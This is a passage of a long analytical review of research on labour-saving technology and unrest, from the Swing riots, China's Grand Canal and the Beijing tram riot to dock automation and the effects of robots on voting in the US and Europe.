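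The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine also should not be taken literally because it implies more riots than the data contain. The study counts about 600 machines, which at 6.4 riots each would have caused about 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. Allowing for missing machines does not change the implied total, because there would be nine times as many machines, each with a ninth of the effect. Statistical error may explain part of the excess, since the margin around the estimate runs from about 3 to 10 riots per machine. The estimate also describes machines that farmers installed because of their soil, and these may have caused more riots than the rest. Contagion could also have raised the estimate if parishes on light soil had neighbours on light soil and riots spread from those neighbours.

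A more serious possibility is that soil affected riots in some way other than through machines. Wheat farms might, for example, have hired their workers on less secure terms. Caprettini and Voth checked for obvious differences and found that heavy soil was unrelated to poor relief, population density, the share of workers in farming, the share of land under cereals, or unrest before 1830. A modest difference in earlier unrest would have been hard to detect, however, because their newspaper search found only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines between 1758 and 1829, spread over many parishes.

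The 2018 policy brief describes an earlier design in which Caprettini and Voth used different instruments, namely a United Nations measure of how well land suits wheat and the flow of rivers that could drive a machine. Both predicted more machines and more riots. The agreement between results from three different features of the land makes it more likely that threshing machines did cause unrest, but how many riots each machine caused remains very uncertain.

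### Nearby towns, common land and poor relief

The simple link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing centres as in those farther away. Caprettini and Voth identified 15 centres, including Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham and London, and divided the parishes into a nearer and a farther half, split at about 74 kilometres from a centre. The result fits Hirschman's idea of exit, although at such distances a labourer would have had to leave home to take a job in a town.

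The link between threshing machines and riots was also markedly stronger where more of the common land had been enclosed by 1820. Families without the right to graze animals on a common depended on wages, so they had less to live on when threshing work disappeared.

Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. Soil is too weak a predictor of machines within these smaller groups, so they had to rely on the simple estimates, which have all the problems described above. They also had enclosure data only for whole districts, not for each parish. Parishes near manufacturing towns differed from remote ones in more than the availability of jobs. For instance, they may have had higher farm wages, which would have made losing winter work less of a hardship.

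The evidence on poor relief is weaker still. In the policy brief, Caprettini and Voth report that machines had less effect on unrest in parishes with more generous relief. In the published article, they omit this comparison and say they lacked the data to control for discontent with the relief system. They had relief spending figures for only 1,251 parishes. High spending is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a parish treated its poor well or had many of them. In the American Economic Association's article on the study, Voth argues that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. He may well be right, but the riots of 1830 provide little direct support for this claim.

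### How the riots spread

Neighbouring parishes often had similar soil, wages and harvests, so riots could cluster without one causing another. To account for this, Leon-Ablan and colleagues tracked 10,335 English parishes weekly for 40 weeks, from late June 1830 to early April 1831. Poverty and farming methods hardly changed in that time, and news travelled slowly enough for the spread of riots to be visible in weekly data. The researchers could therefore compare each parish with itself in other weeks, after allowing for the national trend, and test whether a riot became more likely just after one nearby.

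One extra riot within 10 kilometres of a parish led to 0.0029 more riots there the following week, more than half the average of 0.0054 riots per parish per week. A typical parish had 34 neighbours within this distance, so one riot led to about 0.1 more riots in the surrounding area a week later. At the height of the unrest, a riot in a previously quiet area led to about 1.7 more the next week, enough for the number of riots to grow explosively. The effect fell sharply after early December.

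Estimates of how much contagion mattered vary widely. In a 2017 draft, Leon-Ablan and colleagues calculated that it multiplied the effect of local conditions by 2.65, while *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* put the figure above three. The later version of the contagion study gives a much lower average over all 40 weeks, at about 0.13 further riots in the long run for every initial one. That average includes many quiet weeks, so it will understate contagion in November, but the size of the multiplier clearly depends on how researchers model the spread.

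Small incidents such as arson and threatening letters spread about twice as readily as large ones such as machine breaking and wage riots. Anyone could copy a fire or a letter, but large incidents required organising a crowd, and machine breaking also required a machine nearby. Fairs, where people from different villages met to trade, helped the riots spread, but Leon-Ablan and colleagues found no sign that coach stops or local newspapers did.

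They also found that an arrest reduced later rioting in the same parish but had no effect on neighbouring ones, apparently because news of arrests elsewhere did not deter labourers. The records of local repression are thin, and arrests are an imperfect proxy for troops and patrols. Still, the result suggests that a government will struggle to contain riots that spread quickly if it punishes rioters one village at a time.

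Organisation seems to have mattered as well. Leon-Ablan and colleagues had no list of local activists, so they counted the petitions each parish sent to Parliament between 1828 and 1831 on slavery, political reform and Catholic rights. Riots spread more easily to parishes that had sent more petitions. This agrees with Tilly's view that grievances need organisers to turn into protest. However, larger parishes with more traders and professional people also sent more petitions, so the count reflects more than activism. The Journal of Politics, which published the study, replicated its analysis.

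### The reform election of 1831

The riots took place between two general elections, in the summer of 1830 and from April to June 1831. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and landowners controlled many seats outright. The Whigs wanted to give seats to the growing industrial cities and votes to more property owners, and the Tories opposed them. In March 1831 the Whigs' reform bill survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called the second election, which was in effect a referendum on the bill, and the Whigs won a solid majority.

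Aidt and Franck asked whether voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to support reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the 1831 election results with earlier support for the Whigs. Most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland, so their voters had often seen the violence. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points.

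Nationally, that share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They describe this as about half of the increase, but by their own figures it is nearer to two-fifths. They found larger effects with two other methods. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the Whig share was about 14 points higher in the first group. They also used travel time by road from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots, as an instrumental variable, and that estimate was large enough to account for the whole Whig gain.

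The instrumental estimate assumes that distance from Kent affected the election only through the riots. But places farther from Kent were also generally farther from London, where the national newspapers were printed, and from much of the grain-growing south-east. Aidt and Franck controlled for links to London and types of farming, but they could not rule out every regional difference. Their simpler checks are more convincing. The location of the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before most of the riots, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no effect on the vote in 1831. To explain the estimate made without the instrument, unmeasured differences between constituencies would have to be about two and a half times as strong as the measured ones. In the study of threshing machines, they would have to be about half as strong.

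Aidt and Franck read their findings as support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that a temporary threat of revolution can persuade an elite to share power. The fit is only partial, because the farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Great Reform Act of 1832 enfranchised better-off householders and tenants, increasing the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the population to between 4 and 6 per cent. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would keep radical leaders from joining forces with the poor. Many Whigs had favoured such a reform long before the riots. The government that introduced it had also arrested the rioters.

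The reform could also have failed after the election. The House of Lords rejected the bill later in 1831, and Grey resigned in May 1832. Protests and riots followed in the towns of the Midlands and the North, some supported by middle-class reform groups. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the Tories gave way. The Swing riots probably helped reform win its majority in the Commons, but these later protests by other people helped get it through the Lords.

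### Whether the riots slowed the adoption of machines

In the abstract of the first version of *Rage against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper, Caprettini and Voth also wrote that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas that had seen riots. They repeated the claim in the 2018 policy brief. They wrote that farmers in those areas had avoided new machines of all kinds, and that after 1830 patenting rates were higher in parishes farther from the violence, a pattern they had not found in patents from before 1830.

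The abstract of the article that Caprettini and Voth published in 2020 does not mention this, and neither result appears in the article itself. They say only that the riots had lasting political consequences, for which they cite Aidt and Franck. The claim now rests on a working paper and a policy brief. The omission does not mean that the claim was wrong, since authors often cut results to shorten a paper.

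The finding about patents also has an obvious alternative explanation. Most of the riots took place in the farming counties of the south and east. Places far from them included the industrial towns of the north, where invention might have sped up after 1830 even without the riots. A convincing test would have to compare places that had similar industries and prospects before the riots.

There is slightly more published evidence that farmers avoided machines before any riot took place, though it is also weak. In the 2019 appendix, parishes with machines in the first two decades of the century had slightly less unrest than others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Caprettini and Voth say it may mean that farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble. They also cite an Oxfordshire farmer who, according to an 1852 book, gave up the plough and had his land dug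 with spades because he had so many men to employ. The passage they quote is about surplus labour and does not mention riots.

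## Later displacements, 1826 to 1980, and what predicted violence

Few later displacements are as well documented as the Swing riots. The closest comes from nineteenth-century China, where sea-going ships took over grain shipments that boatmen had carried along the Grand Canal for centuries. In *Rebel on the Canal*, Cao and Chen (2021) tested whether the counties that lost this traffic became more rebellious.

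### China's Grand Canal

The canal ran 1,776 kilometres from Hangzhou to Beijing and carried about 560 million pounds of tax rice to the capital each year. The grain boats could also carry other goods duty-free, and private traders used the canal. The traffic gave work to sailors, dockers, boatbuilders and innkeepers in the towns along the route.

In 1825 floods broke the canal where it met the Yellow River, and in 1826 the government tried sending the rice by sea. Reformers argued that ships were faster and cheaper and needed fewer workers, while opponents warned of disorder. The government returned to the canal the next year and maintained it for about two more decades. It moved further towards sea transport in the late 1840s, and after 1855 it stopped sending rice by canal and let the waterway silt up. The population of Linqing, a trading city that had grown rich on the canal, fell from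 more than 200,000 in the late eighteenth century to under 50,000 by the early twentieth.

Cao and Chen used the Qing court's official records to count the rebellions that broke out in 575 counties between 1650 and 1911. They found 1,144. The canal ran through or beside 73 of the counties, and they compared these with the rest:

effect of losing the canal = change in canal counties after 1826 − change in other counties after 1826

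Subtracting the change in other counties removes the effect of anything that made the whole region more rebellious. The method assumes that rebellion would have followed the same trend in both groups without the canal's decline, as it did in the fifty years before 1826.

After 1826 the canal counties had about 0.039 more rebellions a year per million people, or one more per million people every 26 years. That increase equals 117 per cent of the average for all counties and years. The American Economic Association's *Does disruption of major trade routes fuel social unrest?* describes canal counties as more than twice as rebellious as other regions after the closure, but that misreads the 117 per cent figure, which compares the increase with the overall average.

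The canal explains only a small part of the turmoil in the region. A 117 per cent increase in the average number of rebellions per county would add about 0.65 rebellions a year in the 73 canal counties combined. Total rebellions across all 575 counties rose from 1.35 a year before 1825 to 10.55 a year afterwards. The rough estimate for the canal counties leaves out neighbouring counties, where Cao and Chen also found some effect up to 150 kilometres from the canal.

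The best evidence that the canal mattered comes from comparing its northern and southern halves. The canal stayed navigable south of the Yellow River, and rebellions there did not increase relative to other southern counties. The whole effect came from the north, where the canal became almost unusable. Cao and Chen also found no comparable increase along the Yangtze, the Yellow River, the coast or the government's courier roads.

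The dates are harder to defend. Brunet, in *Shuo Chen & Yiming Cao*, quotes an objection by Taisu Zhang, a historian at Yale. Zhang thought the basic conclusion was probably right, but asked why a one-year experiment in 1826 would have caused unrest two decades before the lasting reforms. Cao and Chen argue that, after the experiment, merchants knew the canal could close and that traffic was already declining. Customs records from the depot at Huai'an show trade falling by about 30 per cent between 1818 and 1831, but part of that fall may have come before the experiment. Their figures for rice shipments are sparse, but show traffic dropping in the early 1830s and recovering around 1840, while rebellions in canal counties rose and then fell.

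Starting the comparison in the late 1840s would answer Zhang's objection, but the Taiping Rebellion, a vast civil war that began in 1851, could then also explain the result. Cao and Chen get a similar result using only the years 1801 to 1850, which rules out the Taiping as the explanation, but the canal was still open for most of the second half of that period.

It is also unclear how much of the unrest came from lost jobs. The canal's decline damaged trade too, and Chen, Li and Yao (2024), in *Canal and trade*, estimate that it made grain markets 30 per cent less integrated for more than seventy years. To isolate the effect of boatmen losing their jobs, Cao and Chen looked at places near the Yangtze, where boatmen could find other work on the water. The decline's effect on unrest grew with distance from the river, as would be expected if unemployed boatmen were rebelling, but the estimates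 were too imprecise to be conclusive. They found no sign that weaker repression was to blame, since existing rebel bands attacked canal counties less often after 1826.

The boatmen were well organised. By the late eighteenth century, their officially approved association, which found them work, had more than 50,000 registered members. When the work ended, the association could recruit them for crime instead, and historians see it as the main forerunner of the Green Gang, one of China's most powerful criminal organisations in the early twentieth century.

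### Silesia in 1844 and Beijing in 1929

In June 1844 hand-loom weavers revolted in Peterswaldau and Langenbielau, two villages in Prussian Silesia. Competition from machine-made cloth, much of it British, had pushed down prices, so local merchants paid the weavers less for each piece. A crowd wrecked the house and stores of the Zwanziger brothers, who were notorious for low pay, but spared a manufacturer with a better reputation. The next day soldiers fired on a crowd in Langenbielau and killed 11 people. Reinforcements ended the revolt within days, and courts sent dozens of weavers to prison.

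Like the Nottinghamshire knitters, the Silesian weavers attacked employers over pay. Many of the machines that were ruining them were in another country. Displacement by foreign competition can therefore cause unrest in places that have not adopted the technology, and a study that counted only local machines would miss this cause.

Trams began running in Beijing in December 1924, after years of argument. The main controversy was over the jobs of rickshaw pullers, according to *Strand, David. Rickshaw Beijing* (patrickhcc, 2010), an outline of the historian David Strand's book. The city had about 60,000 pullers in the 1920s, nearly one in six of its working men between 16 and 50, and many had started pulling after losing another job. The city's Chamber of Commerce took up their cause in 1922, partly because some members disliked the businessmen who owned tram shares.

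On the afternoon of 22 October 1929, pullers began ordering passengers off the trams. They smashed windows and shelters, cut power lines and pushed trams off the rails. In *Rickshaw Beijing* (1993), Strand titles his chapter on the riot "Machine-Breakers". Jonathan Spence, reviewing the book in the *New York Review of Books*, writes that the crowd wrecked or destroyed 60 of the 90 trams then running. *Rickshaw Men Wreck 100 Trams* (1929), a cable printed in the Christchurch *Star*, put the number at 100 in its headline and reported that the police concentrated on keeping bystanders safe. Soldiers cleared the streets that night with blank rounds and rifle butts. Nobody died in the riot, but the authorities arrested 200 pullers, jailed 35 and had four leaders shot.

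The trams had been running for almost five years by then, so competition from them cannot explain why the riot happened that day. Spence also mentions friction with the militant tram workers' union, quarrels among the leaders of the pullers' own new union, and students who took long rides to campus and ran inside without paying. The national government had moved to Nanjing the year before, so the pullers had probably lost some of their better-off passengers. Trams were still an obvious target. A similar outbreak had occurred in Hangzhou that April, when pullers burned cars and tipped others into a lake (Grey River Argus, *War on Motors*, 1929). Garage workers there burned more than fifty rickshaws in return.

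### Telephone operators

American telephone operators lost their jobs to machines in the same years, with no comparable violence. Operators connected early telephone calls by hand at a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network.

Cities automated their telephone exchanges at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare young women in a city that had just automated with those in cities where operators still connected calls. Automation eliminated most operator jobs, but it did not reduce employment among the young women who entered the labour market later. They found clerical jobs of similar skill or lower-skilled service jobs, some of them in new kinds of work.

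The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to trace them from one census to the next, including those who had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators in automated cities were more likely than those elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Total employment figures would not have shown these losses.

The operators had shown that they could organise. In April 1919 about 8,000 of them went on strike in New England and won higher pay, but a second strike in 1923 failed and broke their union there. Most operators were young and single, and many expected to leave within a few years to marry, so the company could shed part of its workforce by not replacing women who left.

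Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) also reports that AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators, who had once made up more than half of its workforce. At any one exchange, however, engineers usually switched over all the lines in a single night. Because the change was gradual across the country, few cities lost their operators at the same time, and a woman who lost her job could look for another in a local economy that was otherwise much the same.

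### Farm tractors

The United States had about 250,000 farm tractors in 1920 and more than 4.5 million in 1960. Over those forty years, the number of people living on farms fell from about 32 million to under 16 million. Tractors were only one reason, but they let one family work land that had once supported several.

The hardest displacement was in the cotton-growing South during the 1930s. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton to raise prices. Many owners evicted their tenants and spent some of the money on tractors. Black and white tenants in Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in 1934 and went on strike, and in January 1939 more than a thousand evicted sharecroppers camped beside the highways of south-eastern Missouri to draw attention to their situation. Planters and local police committed most of the violence, beating union members and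 breaking up their meetings.

The tenants had as much reason for anger as the Swing rioters, but they were poorly placed to act on it. They lived far apart and often owed money to the landowner, and in most of the South black tenants could not vote. From 1940 the war economy and northern factories offered them work elsewhere, and millions left.

This migration also encouraged farmers to buy machines, so not all of the fall in farm work was displacement. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu showed this in *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), a study of the 1927 Mississippi flood. Black workers left the flooded counties in large numbers, and landowners there then mechanised faster than those in similar counties that had not flooded. Mechanisation is unlikely to cause riots when the workers it replaces have already left.

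### The docks

Dockers had much more power than tenant farmers, because a few thousand of them could close a port. In the 1950s they still moved most cargo by hand, in sacks, crates and barrels. Their unions had won rules on the size of work gangs and the weight of each load, and some rules made the men handle the same goods twice. Employers on the US West Coast wanted to end these practices and bring in machines.

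Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, decided that the union would lose if it tried to stop the machines and should demand payment for accepting them. In October 1960 the union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let the employers change working methods and introduce new equipment. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund and promised not to lay off any fully registered docker. The fund guaranteed minimum weekly earnings and gave long-serving men nearly $8,000 when they retired. Members approved the agreement by about two to one.

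The agreement held partly because trade through the ports grew so much that employers hardly had to use the earnings guarantee. It was less generous to men with less seniority, and casual workers got no guarantee. As containers spread, the jobs of packing and unpacking them moved from the docks to inland warehouses. The agreement had brought roughly a decade of industrial peace, but it had not settled who would do this new work. In 1971 West Coast dockers began a strike that lasted 134 days, with a court-ordered break in the middle.

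The pattern was similar at other ports. In New York in the mid-1960s, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, accepted smaller work gangs in exchange for a guaranteed annual income. In Britain dockers picketed the inland container depots that were taking their work, and in July 1972 a court jailed five of their shop stewards for refusing to stop. Strikes spread so quickly that the men were free within a week. The protests were strikes and pickets rather than riots, though some of the picketing was illegal.

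Automation was still an issue on the American docks half a century later. In June 2024 the ILA broke off contract talks because an automated gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was letting lorries in without union labour. On 1 October some 45,000 dockers from Maine to Texas walked out, in the union's first coast-wide strike since 1977. They returned after three days, when the employers offered a pay rise of 62 per cent over six years and both sides agreed to keep negotiating over automation.

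They settled that dispute in January 2025, and union members approved the contract the following month with almost 99 per cent in favour. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works with no human involvement. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, but must hire at least one worker for each crane they add. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had backed the union in December 2024, saying that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers.

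The 1960 agreement let machines replace labour and compensated the workers, while the 2025 contract limits how much labour machines can replace. Both show that workers facing displacement can win large concessions without violence if stopping work is costly enough to others. Workers lose that power once employers no longer need them, so the unions had to use it while the machines were still being introduced.

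### Resignation in Marienthal

Marienthal, a village south-east of Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed for good in early 1930, leaving the villagers with nothing to bargain with. Three-quarters of the 478 families came to live on unemployment payments. Many socialists of the time expected mass unemployment to radicalise workers, and some governments feared it would. In the winter of 1931–32, a team led by the social psychologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied its effects in the village and published the results as *Marienthal* (1933).

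The researchers kept a file on every family and combined interviews with records that did not depend on what people told them. They collected diaries of how villagers spent the day, examined what they bought and ate, read school essays and timed people walking down the main street. To gain the villagers' trust, they also ran a clothing collection, a medical clinic and sewing classes.

They found little sign of revolt. They classed 69 per cent of families as resigned. These families kept their homes and children in order but had given up planning or hoping for anything better. Another 23 per cent were "unbroken" and still made plans, and 8 per cent were in despair or apathetic. Loans from the workers' library fell by half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging and men who had once complained of having no time to read now had plenty. Political newspapers lost readers and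 most clubs lost members. There were also more anonymous letters informing on neighbours who earned money while claiming benefits.

Attitudes varied with income. Unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, and apathetic families averaged 19. The families who had fallen furthest were the least likely to act, which differs from Gurr's prediction. This also complicates the economists' view that people with little to lose are more willing to riot. Benefits may have given the villagers something to lose, since anyone caught doing paid work could forfeit them, but the benefits were low and many were about to run out.

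Marienthal was one village studied at one point in time, and its factory closed because of a slump, not because machines replaced the workers. The researchers had no similar village with a working factory to compare it with. Elsewhere in Austria, armed Social Democrats fought government forces in Vienna and other industrial towns in February 1934, though they rose against the destruction of their party and of democracy, not against unemployment.

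### Budget cuts and unrest

In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth examined whether cuts in government spending led to instability in European countries from 1919 to 2008. They measured instability by adding up the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in each country and year.

In years when spending rose, countries had fewer than 1.5 such events on average. When governments cut spending by at least 1 per cent of national income, the average rose to nearly two, and after cuts of 5 per cent or more it passed three. Recessions do not seem to account for this, because the link remained when Ponticelli and Voth allowed for economic growth. Tax rises had much less effect than spending cuts of a similar size. People may react more strongly to losing a benefit they rely on than to paying a little more tax, or the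 cuts may have fallen on people who were more willing to protest.

A government that cuts spending because it has lost the confidence of lenders may also be weak in other ways that invite protest, and controlling for economic growth does not rule this out. The measure of unrest combines lawful demonstrations and strikes with violence, so a doubling of events need not mean twice as many riots. The study also covers spending of all kinds, not specifically support for displaced workers. It gives some reason to expect that withdrawing support during a period of job losses would increase protest, but it cannot show that introducing new support would prevent it.

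### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with the English ones. Many entries are judgements, especially those for income support and legal channels, where records are thin.

| Case | Reaction | Speed | Concentration | Other work | Income support | Organisation | Legal channels | Simultaneous shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, 1770s–1830s | Some early riots, then mostly quiet | Decades | Low | Weaving for some families | Parish relief | Weak | Few | Wars, some bad harvests |
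| Luddites, 1811–16 | Machine breaking, raids, a murder | Years | High | Scarce in the slump | Parish relief | Strong in some trades | Petitions, which failed | War, lost exports, dear food |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Over 3,000 incidents | About 20 years | Grain-growing areas | Scarce in winter | Parish relief, under strain | Local and informal | Few, no vote | Failed harvest |
| Grand Canal, from 1826 | More rebellions | Decades, with a reversal | High | Better near other routes | Unclear | Strong among boatmen | Few | Foreign and civil war |
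| Silesia, 1844 | Brief revolt | Decades | High | Scarce | Little | Informal | Few | Falling cloth prices |
| Beijing trams, 1929 | One night of rioting | Five years | One city | Scarce | Little | New, divided union | Weak | Civil wars, loss of the capital |
| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | Quiet | Decades nationally, one night locally | Low | Clerical and service jobs | Limited | Weak after 1923 | Votes and strikes | Depression from 1929 |
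| US tractors, 1920–60 | Strikes and protest camps | Decades | Whole farm regions | Scarce in the 1930s, then plentiful | Some federal relief | Weak | Closed to most black southerners | Depression, drought |
| West Coast docks, from 1960 | Agreement, later a strike | About 20 years | High | Existing jobs guaranteed | Generous | Strong | Collective bargaining | None of this scale |
| Marienthal, from 1930 | Resignation | Months | One village | Almost none | Low, time-limited | Strong, then fading | Votes and unions | Depression |

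The speed of job loss does not predict which of these cases turned violent. Marienthal lost its work faster than any of the others and stayed calm, while the Silesian weavers revolted after decades of decline. It is hard to draw a rule from this because speed matters mainly relative to how fast people can find other work or governments can arrange help. No study cited here measures the effect of speed separately.

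There is better evidence that unrest was less likely where other work was available. Threshing machines had a weaker link with the Swing riots near manufacturing towns, and the canal's decline caused less rebellion in counties on an alternative road north. However, the Swing result is only suggestive, and the canal result is about trade routes as much as jobs. Marienthal doesn't fit the pattern, because it had almost no other work and no riots.

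Some quantitative evidence also suggests that geographically concentrated job losses made unrest more likely. Cao and Chen found larger increases in rebellion where more of a county's market towns lay close to the canal. In England, unrest spread between neighbouring parishes. Neither finding separates the effect of many people losing work in one place from the effect of more work being lost in total.

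Ponticelli and Voth provide the main measured evidence on income support, with the limits already described. On legal channels, they found that countries with stronger checks on executive power had less unrest after cuts, but democracies and autocracies in general reacted similarly. The contrast between dockers, who could bargain, and croppers, who had lost their case in Parliament, is consistent with this finding, but it is only a comparison of two groups.

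Organisation can lead to violence or to a negotiated settlement. The Swing riots spread more easily to parishes that had sent more petitions, and the boatmen's associations probably helped turn unemployment into violence. The dockers' union was stronger than any of these and negotiated a contract. Plausibly, organisation makes a group better at whatever it is trying to do, and groups with a legal way to win are less likely to riot. None of these studies directly tests that combined explanation.

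Every violent case in the table coincided with some other hardship. In the canal study, while the canal worked, years of unusual temperatures increased conflict less in the counties along it than in others, presumably because food and goods could still reach them. This protection disappeared after the canal declined. Losing a livelihood may therefore contribute to revolt mainly by leaving people less protected in the next bad year, rather than by provoking it immediately. But the Depression also coincided with two of the quiet cases, so hardship alone was not enough to cause violence.

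With ten cases and seven conditions, many explanations would fit the table equally well. The choice of cases can also mislead, because historians write more about riots than about their absence, which can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose that 200 towns lose work to a machine and bread is expensive in 180 of them. Riots break out in 18 of those 180 towns and in 2of the other 20. The rate is one in ten in both groups, so the price of bread made no difference. But a historian who studied only the 20 towns that rioted would find that bread was expensive in 18 of them, and might wrongly conclude that expensive bread causes riots.

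The same bias makes displacement seem to lead to violence more often than it does. The Luddites are famous, but hand spinning had employed far more people and disappeared with so little trouble that economic historians have only recently tried to count the jobs. Even during the Swing riots, most parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no unrest.

Caprettini and Voth avoided part of the problem by including every parish they could, and Cao and Chen did the same with counties. Yet researchers chose to study England in 1830 and northern China after 1826 because those places were known for unrest. Their estimates help explain where violence breaks out in a country that is already unsettled. To learn how often labour-saving technology unsettles a country, researchers would need to start with a list of technologies that displaced workers, chosen without knowing which ones led to riots.

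## Industrial robots and voting, from the 1990s to the early 2020s

Workers rarely attacked the industrial robots that spread through Western factories from the 1990s. Most of these workers could vote, unlike the farm labourers of 1830, so economists and political scientists looked for a reaction in election results. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, took the English machinery riots as their starting point and asked whether Americans who had lost out to robots were more likely to vote for radical change.

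The way firms cut jobs may help explain the calm. In Germany, factory workers generally kept their jobs while their employers hired fewer young people, much as AT&T had shrunk its workforce by not replacing operators who left. *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022) reviews research suggesting that new service jobs made up for the lost factory ones. American workers fared worse. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot eliminated about six jobs in the surrounding area, and a later study found that six in ten displaced workers left the labour force.

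### Measuring exposure to robots

No official record shows who lost a job to a robot. Researchers instead estimate exposure, meaning how far robots could have replaced workers in a particular place or with a particular background. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts robots by country and industry but not by town. Frey and colleagues combined its figures with local employment data:

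exposure of an area = sum over industries of (share of the area's workers in the industry × national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose 10 per cent of a town's workers make cars and the rest work in shops and offices. If carmakers across the country add 20 robots per thousand workers, and shops and offices add none, the town's exposure is 0.1 × 20, or 2 robots per thousand workers. The town gets this score even if its own factory bought no robots. This is useful because the score hardly depends on the local factory's decisions, which the local economy might influence.

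The car industry has more than 70 per cent of the robots in the federation's figures, so the score largely measures how much a place depends on making cars. Anything else that happened to car-making towns can then look like an effect of robots. The federation also leaves out software and single-purpose machines, so these studies miss most office automation.

Exposure is harder to measure for individuals, because a person's current job may itself be a result of automation. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, give the example of a factory worker who loses a well-paid job to a robot and becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. Judged by the new job, this person looks safe from robots. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs people of the same age, sex, education and region would have held in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived:

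vulnerability = sum over occupations of (chance of holding that job in the early 1990s × how easily machines could do it)

They then multiplied this by the recent growth in the country's stock of robots. For example, someone with an even chance of operating machinery (scored at 0.9) or selling insurance (scored at 0.3) has a vulnerability of 0.6. If the number of robots grew by 20 per cent over two years, that person's exposure is 0.12.

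### The American election of 2016

Across 3,108 counties, Frey and colleagues compared the rise in robot exposure between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. Before they adjusted for other differences between counties, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with an extra 2.0 percentage points for Donald Trump. The figure fell to 1.2 when they adjusted for unemployment, education, age, race, manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports, and to 0.5 when they also compared counties only with others in the same state.

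Their preferred estimate, 1.3 points, used each area's mix of industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable, because recent events could not have changed that mix. But many places that made cars in 1980 still made them in 2016, so the method does not rule out other shocks to the car industry. A second instrument added the pace of robot adoption in ten European countries. It barely predicted American exposure once the researchers included all their controls, and the resulting estimate of 6.8 points was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

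By the preferred estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots moved about 0.9 points further towards Trump than one at the 25th. The average county moved 5.9 points towards the Republicans, so robots explain only a small part of the swing, but the election was close enough that even this could have mattered. Frey and colleagues calculated what would have happened if exposure had risen less in the years before the vote.

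| Reduction in the rise in exposure | States that change from Trump to Clinton | Electoral votes, Trump to Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual result) | None | 306 to 232 |
| 10 per cent | Michigan | 290 to 248 |
| 75 per cent | Michigan, Wisconsin | 280 to 258 |
| 95 per cent | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 260 to 278 |

Clinton's victory in the last row depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins by about a hundredth of a percentage point, or several hundred votes out of six million. If the true effect were slightly smaller than 1.3 points, Trump would keep Pennsylvania and the presidency. The estimate's margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 points, and with an effect of 0.5 Clinton would have gained only Michigan. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have been different with fewer robots, but carmakers without them might have lost business to foreign rivals and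 cut jobs anyway.

Robots may have been enough to decide the election, but the study does not establish that they did. In such a close contest, many other influences could also have been enough.

### The radical right in western Europe

Anelli and colleagues studied whether robots increased support for the radical right, meaning nationalist parties that typically oppose immigration, in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They compared districts within the same country and election, and used the growth of robots in the same industries in other countries as their instrumental variable. The radical right's vote share was 1.8 percentage points higher in districts where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between districts, compared with an average vote share of 5.7 per cent.

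The researchers also analysed survey data on about 98,000 voters. A typical difference in individual exposure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points when the researchers relied on expert judgements of which jobs machines could do, and by 1.3 points when they relied on workers' own views, from a 1997 survey, about whether technology was destroying jobs. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), reports that the link remained after accounting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, globalisation and perceived threats to status.

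These checks do not remove one weakness of the individual measure. Everyone voting in the same national election faced the same growth in robots, so differences in their exposure came entirely from age, sex, education and region. Less-educated men in industrial regions might have favoured the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and Anelli and colleagues could not fully allow for those traits because they had built the measure from them. Their regional measure is less open to this objection. When they used it and allowed for each voter's age, sex and education, a typical difference in exposure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 1.4 percentage points.

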